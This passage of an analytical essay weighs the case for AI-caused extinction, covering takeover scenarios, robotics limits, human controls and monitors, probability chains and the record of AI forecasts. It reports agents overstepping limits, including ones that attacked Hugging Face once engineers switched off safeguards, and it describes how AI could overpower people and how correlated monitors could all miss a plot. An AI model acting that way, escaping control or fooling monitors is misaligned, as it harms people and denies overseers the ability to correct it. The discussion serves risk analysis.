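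The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor develop this point in *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They distinguish an AI system's capability from its power, meaning its ability to change the world around it. They accept that capability may rise indefinitely, but think people can prevent it from turning into dangerous amounts of power. Yudkowsky and Soares think nobody could prevent that, so they believe the outcome depends entirely on the AI's goals.

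Cold Takes' *AI could defeat all of us combined* argues that AI systems no more capable than people could outnumber humans, command more resources and defeat them if the systems acted together. This scenario needs no unimaginable inventions, but people would first have to hand over a great deal of computing power and work to AI, which would take time.

Killing everyone is also much harder than winning. A scientist at the RAND Corporation, which researches national security, described in Scientific American a project examining whether AI could cause extinction. The team's starting hypothesis was that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, numerous and widely dispersed. Even a pandemic that killed 99.9% of humanity would leave about eight million survivors. MIRI expects the survivors to die anyway, because self-copying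 machines would produce so much heat and waste that the Earth could become uninhabitable within months, but the AI would first have to build those machines.

Real attacks that use AI are far more ordinary. On 24 November, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" in such attacks since September, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). Attackers had combined automated tools with cheap open models or with illicitly resold access to other models. The agency said the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent than before but not novel, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all those it had seen.

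This counts against the claim that AI already gives attackers capabilities that defenders can't handle. It isn't evidence about AI systems' goals, because people were directing the attacks. It is also weak evidence about the best models, whose success on the UK's simulated network showed that they can do more than cheap open ones.

### Does the scenario need robots?

At first, an AI with an internet connection can get physical work done by paying or persuading people to do it. The Argument notes that AI agents have already talked people into giving them money and have organised events, though not very well. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will not be meaningfully better than trained humans at persuading people to act against their own interests. But a laboratory worker who doesn't know what an order is for would not need that kind of persuasion to fill it.

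Robots matter more at the end. People maintain the power stations, chip factories and data centres that AI depends on, so an AI that killed everyone in 2030 would soon lose its electricity. By MIRI's own reasoning, a system with long-term goals would have good reason to keep people alive until something else could do their work. Even Sable does not kill everyone at once. Its virus causes cancers that people need the AI to cure, and the self-copying factories come later. MIRI expects a superintelligence to prefer tiny machines or engineered microorganisms to humanoid robots, because small things are quicker to build and test. These would still count as robots here, since they would do the work people do now, and nobody has built anything like them.

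General-purpose robots have not kept up with language models. When 1X opened orders for its household robot NEO in October 2025, it planned to have human operators remotely guide the robot through chores it had not learned. After METR's results for Claude Mythos caused alarm in 2026, Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, expected the model to bring "no meaningful improvement on doing physical jobs". His expectation fits the history of self-driving cars, which Narayanan and Kapoor note took more than two decades to develop because companies could not safely let them learn by crashing. Repairing a power grid involves a far wider range of physical tasks than driving.

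A superintelligence might speed up robotics enormously, but it would still need factories and materials. The need for robots is therefore a good reason to expect a gap between an AI takeover and human extinction, and to doubt that both would happen in the three or so years left before 2030. It is a much weaker reason to think that a takeover could not happen, or that people could reverse one.

### Would people stop it?

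Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to change society over decades, which would give people time to react. Electricity took about 40 years to raise productivity noticeably, because owners had to redesign their factories around it. In August 2024, 40% of American adults were using generative AI, but it accounted for at most 3.5% of working hours. Adoption is slowest where mistakes are serious. One tool for predicting sepsis did well in its developer's tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals.

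On this view, AI becomes powerful only as people give it responsibilities, and ordinary controls can limit what it does with them. Organisations can restrict each system to the access its task requires, monitor what it does and make its actions reversible. They can also add automatic cut-offs, as regulators did for share trading after a sudden crash in 2010. Businesses would want most of these controls anyway, because a badly controlled system makes expensive mistakes.

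The Knight First Amendment Institute essay leaves out military AI, which governments might adopt quickly while keeping the details secret. Its evidence on slow adoption also comes mostly from hospitals, factories and offices, but the most capable models run first inside the companies that build them. At OpenAI, agents were doing three days of work for each day of human work by August 2026. Slow adoption elsewhere would not prevent an AI from escaping, though it would limit what the AI could reach afterward.

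Controls also work only if people use them. The Argument doubts that people would follow even a perfect plan for containing a superintelligence, since many already run code from chatbots on their own computers without supervision. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in the summer of 2026 after engineers had switched off safeguards.

Kraus, on the other hand, thinks the book assumes that society will pay too little attention to prevent disaster. When the story begins, Sable can solve the Riemann hypothesis, yet its makers do no real safety testing, there is no meaningful regulation, and nobody suspects that an AI is behind the cyberattacks or the plague. The world was paying more attention when Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026. By then, a British government institute was testing leading models' hacking skills, METR had spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic,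 and OpenAI had abandoned a planned release on safety grounds.

OpenAI's decision is evidence against the fourth premise as well as for the second. But OpenAI gave up fairly little by taking this precaution. GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November, and the company did not stop building more capable models. Yudkowsky and Soares think survival requires a worldwide ban, enforced like a nuclear treaty, and no company has done anything close to that.

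More warnings would probably come first. Noema's *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* describes checkpoints along any path to extinction that would show the danger becoming more pressing. Kraus also suggests using cheap models to read other systems' memories, outputs and emails for signs of a plot. Vaid's results are a reason for caution. If three monitors each miss a plot 10% of the time and their mistakes are independent, all three will miss it once in 1,000 times. If the same influence corrupts all three, that could rise to once in ten. Vaid studied agents doing tasks rather than monitors, so those percentages aren't failure rates for monitoring, but developers would need to check that their monitors fail independently.

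### Multiplying the steps

The table gives two invented sets of probabilities for what happens after somebody builds superintelligence. Each figure assumes the earlier steps have happened.

| Step | Calmer view | More alarmed view |
|---|---|---|
| The AI pursues goals its makers did not intend | 50% | 80% |
| It gets the means to overpower people | 30% | 60% |
| People fail to stop it | 30% | 60% |
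| The result is extinction, not a lesser disaster | 20% | 50% |
| All four | 0.9% | 14% |

As in the earlier invented example, moderate disagreements multiply. Each alarmed figure is 1.6 to 2.5 times the calmer one, but the totals differ by a factor of 16. Anyone whose estimate of each step could be off by a factor of two should not put much trust in the total. The totals also aren't tied to a date. If we use Erdil's 20% chance that AI will surpass every human expert before 2029, the risk from systems built by then is about 0.2% on the calmer view and 3% on the alarmed one.

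Long chains can also make likely events look unlikely. In *Donald Trump's Six Stages of Doom* (2015), the forecaster Nate Silver listed six hurdles between Trump and the Republican nomination. With an even chance at each, the probability of clearing all six was about 2%, but Trump won the nomination. The estimate was flawed because success at each hurdle had a common cause. A candidate who clears the first three is probably more popular than the forecaster thought, and so more likely to clear the rest.

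The same can happen with AI. Suppose a reader thinks the two views in the table are equally likely to be right. The average of the two totals is 7.7%, but averaging the views at each step and then multiplying (65% × 45% × 45% × 35%) gives only 4.6%. The second method is wrong because it ignores the evidence from earlier steps. If an AI had pursued unintended goals, gained the means to overpower people and escaped every attempt to stop it, that would be strong evidence for the alarmed view, and the reader's estimate for the last step should be 46%, not 35%.

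Several routes may also lead to catastrophe. If three routes each carry a 3% risk and are independent, the chance that at least one leads to disaster is 8.7%. If all three depend on the same failure, such as wrong goals, the chance could be as low as 3%. MIRI makes a similar point about a single AI, which could prepare many attacks at once and would need only one to work. If ten independent attacks each had a 10% chance of success, the chance that at least one worked would be 65%. But real attacks would not be independent, and a failed one might alert people in time to prevent the others.

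Some people reject the chain of steps altogether. *An artificially structured argument for expecting AGI ruin* explains that those who expect disaster usually do so because of many separate pieces of evidence rather than a single deduction. That is a reasonable way to form a belief, but it makes the belief harder to check. Breaking an estimate into steps lets others see which step they disagree with, even when the total is unreliable.

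### Catastrophes that need fewer steps

Without the last step in the table, the probability rises from 0.9% to 4.5% on the calmer view and from 14% to 29% on the alarmed one. These larger figures cover any case in which AI overpowers people and they fail to stop it, even if most people survive. Such an outcome could still be permanent, so it is "lesser" only in the number of deaths.

Other catastrophes require even less of an AI. If people use it to make a biological weapon or shut down a power grid, it doesn't need a goal of its own. It also doesn't have to outwit humanity, survive without human help or kill every survivor. A pandemic that killed 1% of the world's population would cause about 80 million deaths without ending civilisation.

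Some who dismiss the risk of extinction take these dangers seriously. In October 2026, a month after telling readers that AI was not going to kill everyone, Marcus warned that it would lead to deaths. Moriarty (2026) reports in *AI expert Gary Marcus warns 'reckless' technology could lead to deaths* that Marcus thinks the industry's self-regulation is inadequate and leaves infrastructure vulnerable. Pinker (2026) also distinguishes AI safety from AI doom in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*

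The two sets of risks call for some of the same precautions. Better security at biological laboratories would hinder both a terrorist and an AI like Sable, and tighter protection of model parameters would make it harder for a thief to steal a model or for a model to copy itself. MIRI wants governments to be able to shut down advanced AI projects quickly, and hopes that people who do not share its fear of extinction will support this as a defence against smaller accidents.

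## How past forecasts fared, and whom to believe

Nobody knows the true probability of each step from a capable model to a catastrophe, so most readers have to rely on somebody else's judgement. Enough predictions about AI have now reached their deadlines to show whose judgement has been good, at least over a year or two.

### *AI 2027* and the AI 2025 survey

The AI Futures Project published *AI 2027* in April 2025. In its story, companies automate coding at the start of 2027 and reach superintelligence by the end of that year. It gives many figures along the way, which makes it unusually easy to check. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, compared the figures for 2025 with what happened. They scored each prediction by how fast real progress was compared with the story. Overall, it was about 65% as fast.

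| Measure | *AI 2027* | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| OpenAI's annualised revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| A leading company is worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon | The curve in the published chart | 66% of that curve's pace |

The grade depends heavily on how it is calculated. The published time-horizon chart contained an error, and progress was at 104% of the pace of the curve the project's model produced. On SWE-bench, Lifland and Kokotajlo start from a best score of 72%, so the rise to 74.5% is about a fifth of the predicted improvement. A commenter in tdo's thread put the best score at the time of publication at about 64%, which would make the rise half of the predicted improvement. Averaging over individual predictions instead of categories gives 75%, though Lifland and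 Kokotajlo think that is a worse indicator.

By July 2026 they had revised the overall figure to about 75%, and in August the AI Futures Project gave a range of 70% to 90%. Part of that increase may have come from the August grading leaving out the benchmark predictions for mid-2025, including the missed one on SWE-bench. The project also admitted some new misses. China's government had apparently not merged the country's AI projects, Anthropic and OpenAI were less secure than the story's leading company, and a survey measure of AI's public prominence had not risen.

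The scenario does much worse when compared with real work. Naam calculates that the 80% horizon in *AI 2027* is 111 times as long as the one for real tasks at OpenAI, and 114 times as long as the one at Google. Generous allowances for impossible tasks and for researchers' familiarity with their own projects cut his ratio of 33 to between four and six. The same allowances here would still leave the scenario's horizon about 13 to 20 times as long as the real one.

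Progress at 65% of the story's pace doesn't necessarily make *AI 2027* a bad forecast, because the authors did not all expect the story to come true on time. Lifland says in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the story's dates were close to Kokotajlo's median when they started writing. By publication, according to the careers charity 80,000 Hours, the authors expected a superhuman coder about a year and a half later than in the story. The story's date was then about 21 months away, so they expected to wait about 39 months, which is 54% of the story's pace. On this rough measure, AI moved more slowly than in *AI 2027* but faster than its authors expected.

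At the start of 2025, a group of forecasters, most of whom expected rapid AI progress, took part in a survey called AI 2025. Their median forecast for the year-end score on SWE-bench, a prominent coding benchmark, was 88%, and the actual score was 81%. Across all the benchmarks in the survey, they were about right on average. They badly underestimated revenue, expecting the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to grow two and a half times, to $16 billion, when it actually grew almost fivefold, to $30 billion. People who were excited about AI therefore did not overestimate everything.

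### Grading the sceptics

Sceptics have rarely published forecasts precise enough to score. Marcus's 2022 essay on deep learning hitting a wall gave no date or measure, and the title of Newport's 2025 essay was a question. If both writers meant that models would improve little over the next year or so, they were wrong, but nobody can calculate by how much.

Two sceptical numerical forecasts did badly. Ge, Bastani and Bastani's more elaborate curve flattened from about July 2026, but METR's measurements were still rising quickly then. Superforecasters gave a 10% chance that anyone would solve another Millennium problem by the end of 2026. One was solved, so their Brier penalty on that question is 0.81, compared with 0.25 for a forecaster who said 50%, though one miss doesn't prove that they are poorly calibrated.

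Other doubters were right. After METR measured GPT-5's 80% horizon at 25 minutes in August 2025, another commenter in the same thread noted that the chart in *AI 2027* required about four hours by the end of the year. The commenter did not expect any model released that year to have eight times GPT-5's horizon. At a 50% success rate, the best model of 2025, Claude Opus 4.5, had only 2.2 times GPT-5's horizon. ryan_greenblatt, who had seen a reasonable case for an eight-hour horizon by August 2025, conceded that month that it had not happened. But Opus 4.6 passed eight hours six months later, so these doubts, though correct about the deadline, would have been a poor guide to the following year.

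Over longer periods, the main error has been to expect AI too late. 80,000 Hours cites Helen Toner's observation that Marcus and the computer scientist Yann LeCun used to think human-level AI was decades away, if it came at all, and now think it is about ten years away. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) finds the same shift in expert surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power. In one large survey of AI researchers, the median date for machines that outperform people at every task moved 13 years earlier in a single year. This past bias is a reason to expect AI sooner than forecasts suggest, but forecasters who have already moved their dates earlier may have corrected enough.

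### Cotra's two forecasts for 2026

On 14 January 2026, Ajeya Cotra predicted METR's 50% time horizon for the end of the year. The record was then about five hours. She reasoned that the long-run trend would give slightly under 20 hours, but raised her median to 24 because growth might have sped up. She put the 20th percentile at about 15 hours and the 80th at about 40.

Three weeks later Anthropic released Opus 4.6, with an estimated horizon of about 12 hours. On 5 March Cotra wrote that her forecast already felt much too conservative. METR's tasks included 19 software problems rated at more than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time. She no longer found it very plausible that agents would still fail half of all 24-hour tasks after ten more months of progress. She guessed that the horizon would be over 100 hours by the end of the year, if METR could measure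 it.

| | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| Cotra's January median for the end of 2026 | 24 hours |
| Cotra's March guess for the end of 2026 | Over 100 hours |
| METR's figure of 20 November | Up to 27 hours |
| The same, extended to 31 December at METR's growth rate | About 35 hours |

If these numbers are right, the January forecast was excellent and the March one was too high by a factor of about three. With a 27-hour horizon, agents still fail almost half of all 24-hour tasks, which she had come to find implausible. The January forecast was also a little lucky, because her own percentiles implied only about a one-in-six chance that her median of 24 hours would be this close to the 27-hour result.

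But METR changed its tasks between the two measurements. Cotra's March guess was about tasks like those in the old suite, while Kinniment and colleagues' figure comes from new, harder ones. Results from the two suites do not seem comparable. Growth from 12 hours in early February to 27 in late November is one doubling every eight months, yet METR found a doubling time of 3.6 months. If 27 hours and 3.6 months are both right, Opus 4.6 would have had a horizon of only about four to six hours on the new tasks, depending on when the current record-holder came out.

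This has two possible explanations. The old suite may have overestimated Opus 4.6's time horizon, which had a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, in which case Cotra reacted to a number that was too high. Or the new tasks may be two to three times as hard for their length, in which case models would have horizons close to 100 hours on the old scale by the end of the year, and her March guess was about right. Other models' scores on both suites would help to distinguish these explanations. If models that the old suite measured well consistently get shorter horizons on the new one, the new tasks are harder for their length.

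Even if the second explanation is correct, the March revision was larger than METR's measurement justified. Her January median implied a horizon of about 6.7 hours for early February, which is inside the confidence interval for Opus 4.6, so the result was compatible with the trend she had already assumed. Doubling the 12-hour figure every 3.6 months gives 96 hours by the end of December, close to her new guess, but she had said she did not take that figure literally. Her other evidence was that agents had built a web browser and a compiler, each of which would have taken a person weeks or months. But those projects came with extremely precise specifications, and she wrote that agents were much better at such work than at METR's tasks.

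The difference between 27 and 100 hours may matter more than it appears to. Cotra suspects that most months-long projects consist of many smaller tasks. If agents could reliably do tasks of about 80 hours, some could manage a project while others did the pieces, and together they could make progress on projects of any length. She thinks this probably won't fully work, because people on a large project benefit from understanding all of it.

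### The swings of 2025 and 2026

Cotra's revision was part of a wider change of mood, the third in little more than a year. OpenAI's first reasoning models made very short timelines popular in early 2025. Altman said his company knew how to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. Amodei expected what he called a "country of geniuses" in a data centre within two to three years.

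By the end of 2025 the mood had reversed. Over the year, the expected arrival of AGI on the forecasting site Metaculus moved from July 2031 to November 2033. 80,000 Hours gives several reasons for the change. Models trained to reason about mathematics and code had not become good at booking a flight or organising an event. More than two thirds of the gain from reasoning seemed to come from giving models more time to think, which companies could not keep increasing at the same rate. The original *AI 2027* model also left out the growing difficulty of finding new improvements, and correcting this delayed its dates by one to two years.

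80,000 Hours recorded this explanation on 29 January 2026 and added an update in February because opinion had already swung back. Anthropic and OpenAI had released much better coding models on the same day, and Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had become hugely popular. In the update, 80,000 Hours suggests that AI may have crossed a threshold of usefulness without improving any faster, and warns that the new excitement was probably excessive, as the calm of the previous October had been.

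Measured progress was much steadier than opinion. The Epoch index put GPT-5, which disappointed many people, in the middle of the recent trend. Opinion can reasonably change while a trend continues, because people learn why it is continuing and what might stop it, but there is a limit to how much a forecaster should swing back and forth. If a forecaster uses evidence correctly, the squared changes in their probability add up on average to p(1 − p) by the time the answer is known, where p is the starting probability. Starting from 50%, that is 0.25. Someone who went from 50% to 80%, down to 40% and back to 80% would have reached 0.41 before learning the answer, which suggests that they overreacted to at least some of the news.

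The AI Futures Project has also revised its forecasts quickly. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. An automated coder is AI so useful that a company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using it. Some of the change came from new measurements. But Kokotajlo had also lowered the 80% horizon he thought an automated coder needed from three years to one, because Opus 4.6 had impressed him. At his estimate of one doubling every four months, that alone brings his date forward by about six months.

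In August the project reported that time horizons, the speed-up of coding and company revenue all pointed to similar dates. It found this somewhat encouraging but acknowledged that the authors might have unconsciously chosen inputs that confirmed their views. At that point Kokotajlo gave a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029. By November, Lifland and colleagues all thought one would probably arrive in 2027. They deserve credit for publishing each revision, which lets others see how unstable the forecasts are. The next update will probably move the dates by a year or so as well, and readers can't know in which direction.

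### Different dates for different milestones

Forecasts that seem to contradict each other often concern different events.

| Who, and when in 2026 | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo, April | Automated coder | Median of mid-2028 |
| Lifland, April | Automated coder | Median of mid-2030 |
| Lifland and colleagues, November | Superhuman AI researcher | Probably 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues, November | AI that can automate all white-collar work | 35% to 65% before 2028 |
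| Dwarkesh Patel, November | AI that matches the best human AI researchers | Within a couple of years |
| Dwarkesh Patel, November | AI that matches the best experts in every field | By 2030 |
| Experts polled by the Forecasting Research Institute, April and May | AI that beats 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | Median of 2050 |
| Superforecasters in the same poll | The same | Median of 2047 |

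In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel says he now expects superintelligence sooner than he did earlier in the year, when he would have put it at least most of a decade away. The speed of progress in mathematics was a major reason for the change. In 2025 he had been a prominent voice for longer timelines, observing that models were becoming impressive much faster than they were becoming useful, so his revision is more informative than another warning from somebody who was already alarmed. But the results that helped persuade him come from mathematics, where AI's answers are easiest to check.

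The Forecasting Research Institute's medians, from *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, assume that the milestone arrives this century. If a typical expert gave an 80% chance of it arriving this century, a median of 2050 would mean a 40% chance by 2050. The AI Futures Project's dates assume that nobody deliberately slows development by much. Without these assumptions, both sets of dates would be later.

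How a milestone is defined can change the forecast by decades. In the survey that Sarma and colleagues cite, the median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047, but the median for full automation of labour was 2116. The superforecasters' date of 2047 came from different people and was for a different milestone. Rewording a question about the same milestone can also move the answer by 10 to 15 years.

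Even so, definitions can't explain the gap between the institute's panel and the people who expect such systems by 2030. Patel expects AI to match the best experts in every field by then, which is harder in most respects than beating a 90th-percentile professional. The panel answered before AI solved the Navier–Stokes problem and the Riemann hypothesis, and before METR assessed Anthropic, so its medians might be earlier now, but they would have to move by nearly two decades to match Patel's date. Sarma and colleagues report that people with similar training, at the same organisations and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions.

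### Why a good record is not enough

A forecaster who predicts benchmark scores accurately has shown skill at extending trends over a year or two. Extinction depends on what goals AI systems would have, whether people could stop them and whether anybody would survive. Benchmark forecasts don't test judgement about those questions. If two forecasters had identical records on twenty benchmarks, but one put the risk of extinction at 1% and the other at 10%, their records wouldn't show which of them was right.

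Forecasters also can't build a track record on extinction itself, because there is only one AI transition. If 30 independent technologies each carried a 10% risk of ending humanity, the chance of surviving all of them would be about 4%. If each carried a 1% risk, it would be about 74%. Surviving all 30 would therefore be strong evidence that the risk was 1% rather than 10%. Even for the earlier stages of the AI transition, Sarma and colleagues say the field has too few resolved forecasts to judge calibration.

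Track records still help with parts of the argument. *AI 2027* has earned some trust on how fast coding ability and revenue grow. It has not earned the same trust on what a superintelligent system would do, because its forecast of how control fails cannot be checked yet. Similarly, if a sceptic correctly said that AI agents would be unreliable in 2025, that is a reason to trust their judgement about products, but it is very little evidence about systems that don't exist yet.

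Selective reporting distorts forecasters' records just as it distorts news about AI models, so it is fairer to look at all of a forecaster's predictions, including the misses. Lifland and Kokotajlo made this possible by publishing a spreadsheet of all their quantitative predictions.

### Is talk of doom marketing?

Ball regards extinction by AI as a story that the industry imposed on everyone else. Gebru and Bender make a related complaint about hype in 2026 in *「超知能」近づく？*, an essay in the Japanese edition of MIT Technology Review. They argue that the summer's hacking incidents were failures of ordinary security and that the mathematical results were less original than they looked. They add that saying a model went rogue shifts responsibility from the company to its product.

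AI companies do have a motive to exaggerate the danger. Anthropic recently sold shares to the public in what Newsroom America describes as a blockbuster offering, and investors may value a technology more if they think it is powerful enough to be dangerous. Strict rules could also hurt smaller competitors more than the companies that ask for them. But companies have less to gain from saying their own products may kill people than from saying AI is powerful and improving. Warning of deaths invites regulation, frightens some investors and gives talented people a reason to work elsewhere.

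Marketing is also a poor explanation for many of the warnings, some of which criticise the AI companies themselves. Bostrom published his in 2014, eight years before ChatGPT. Coxon left Anthropic two months before his shares would have vested. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #81*, he said neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit by early October. Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* quotes him calling the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it is strengthening its controls and slows down when necessary. On 8 October the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio published *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*.

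These departures are good evidence that some insiders are sincere, but they don't show that most agree. The most worried employees are the most likely to leave, and reporters have little reason to write about employees who think the danger is small and so stay. A complaint about a company's culture is also different from a forecast of extinction.

If a reader concludes that a company would issue the same warning whether or not it believed the danger was real, the warning is worthless as evidence. The reader should then return to the probability they held before hearing it. Going lower would mistakenly treat the warning as a sign of safety. The same rule applies to reassurances, such as Anthropic's statement in August that AI had not yet doubled the pace of its research, since a company with shares to sell has reasons to give those too.

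### What insiders know, and who becomes one

Insiders see unreleased models and internal data, so their views might deserve extra weight. In *The AI expectations gap*, Anthropic reported that 91% of the staff who answered its August 2026 survey expect AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of American adults polled that month.

Selection could produce a gap like this even if employees had no special knowledge. Suppose half of all qualified engineers expect such a discovery by 2030, and those who do are ten times as likely to end up at Anthropic as those who don't. Then 10 out of 11 employees, or 91%, would expect it. The assumption isn't absurd, because somebody who thinks AI is overhyped has little reason to join a company devoted to it. Employees may also absorb their colleagues' opinions, and those who answered the survey may be more enthusiastic than those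 who didn't.

In the survey, the staff and the public largely agreed on what AI could already do, so they disagreed mostly about the future. Insiders might still have better grounds for their expectations, since they watch several generations of models improve before the public sees them. Events since August favour the staff in mathematics, at least. The field has no Nobel prize, but the Navier–Stokes and Riemann results are discoveries of that stature.

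Insiders' dated forecasts are a better test than their general optimism, and an important one can soon be checked. Anthropic has predicted "powerful AI" by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gives this a chance of around 6%, using the analyst's own more precise definition, but credits the company for making a prediction. Unless something changes very quickly, Anthropic will probably miss the date. In observations from 23 September, METR (2026) judged Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above an earlier model on checkable tasks, but thought it probably could not fully automate AI research and development.

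So far, insiders seem better than the public at anticipating what AI can do in its strongest fields, but too optimistic about how soon it will do everything else. A sensible reader would take them seriously when they describe a result they have seen, and discount their dates for systems that nobody has built. Their knowledge of AI systems does not make them authorities on whether a superintelligence would kill everyone. Hubinger's view deserves attention because he works on alignment every day, but many alignment researchers chose the job because they were already worried.

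### How to read evidence that somebody has hidden

Because of Anthropic's redactions, readers of METR's assessment have to trust METR's interpretation of evidence they can't see. METR says much of that evidence could plausibly be read in several ways. METR was free to share its main conclusions about risk and to disclose whether they depended on redacted material.

Readers can't safely infer from the redactions that the hidden evidence is alarming or that it is weak. The details that Anthropic removed to avoid helping other developers could include a method that works extremely well, which would suggest more acceleration to come, or a bottleneck that competitors could learn to avoid, which would suggest less. Unless readers know which kind of detail is missing, the redactions should leave their central estimate roughly where it was and widen the range around it.

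METR's main estimate of Anthropic's speed-up is 2, with a range of 1.3 to 3 that is roughly symmetric around 2 on a logarithmic scale. Suppose an outsider thinks METR's interpretation of the evidence could be wrong by about as much again, independently of the uncertainty METR described. Independent errors combine as the square root of the sum of their squares, so the outsider's central estimate is still 2, but the range is about 1.4 times as wide on that scale, or roughly 1.1 to 3.6. If METR's range had an 80% chance of containing the truth, the outsider's chance that the true figure is above 3 rises from 10% to 18%, and so does the chance that it is below 1.3.

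After this calculation, very fast progress and very modest progress both look more likely. The higher chance of very fast progress might lead a reader who cares most about avoiding a catastrophe to take more precautions. But a reader deciding whether to announce that an intelligence explosion is coming in 2027 should be more hesitant, given the higher chance of very modest progress.

Editing can be harder for readers to allow for than redaction. METR drafted its summary of Claude Mythos 5.2 for Anthropic's own report on the model, and Anthropic could review and edit the draft before METR approved the final text. METR discloses this arrangement, but readers of the final version can't see which sentences changed. METR's approval limits how misleading the changes could be, but readers still can't tell what a fully independent summary would have included.

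Readers can also easily count the same hidden evidence several times when forecasts rely on a shared source. Mowshowitz wrote that METR's redacted assessment led many people to expect faster progress, and Lifland and colleagues named it as the biggest single reason for their new dates. An error in that assessment would therefore affect all of these forecasts.
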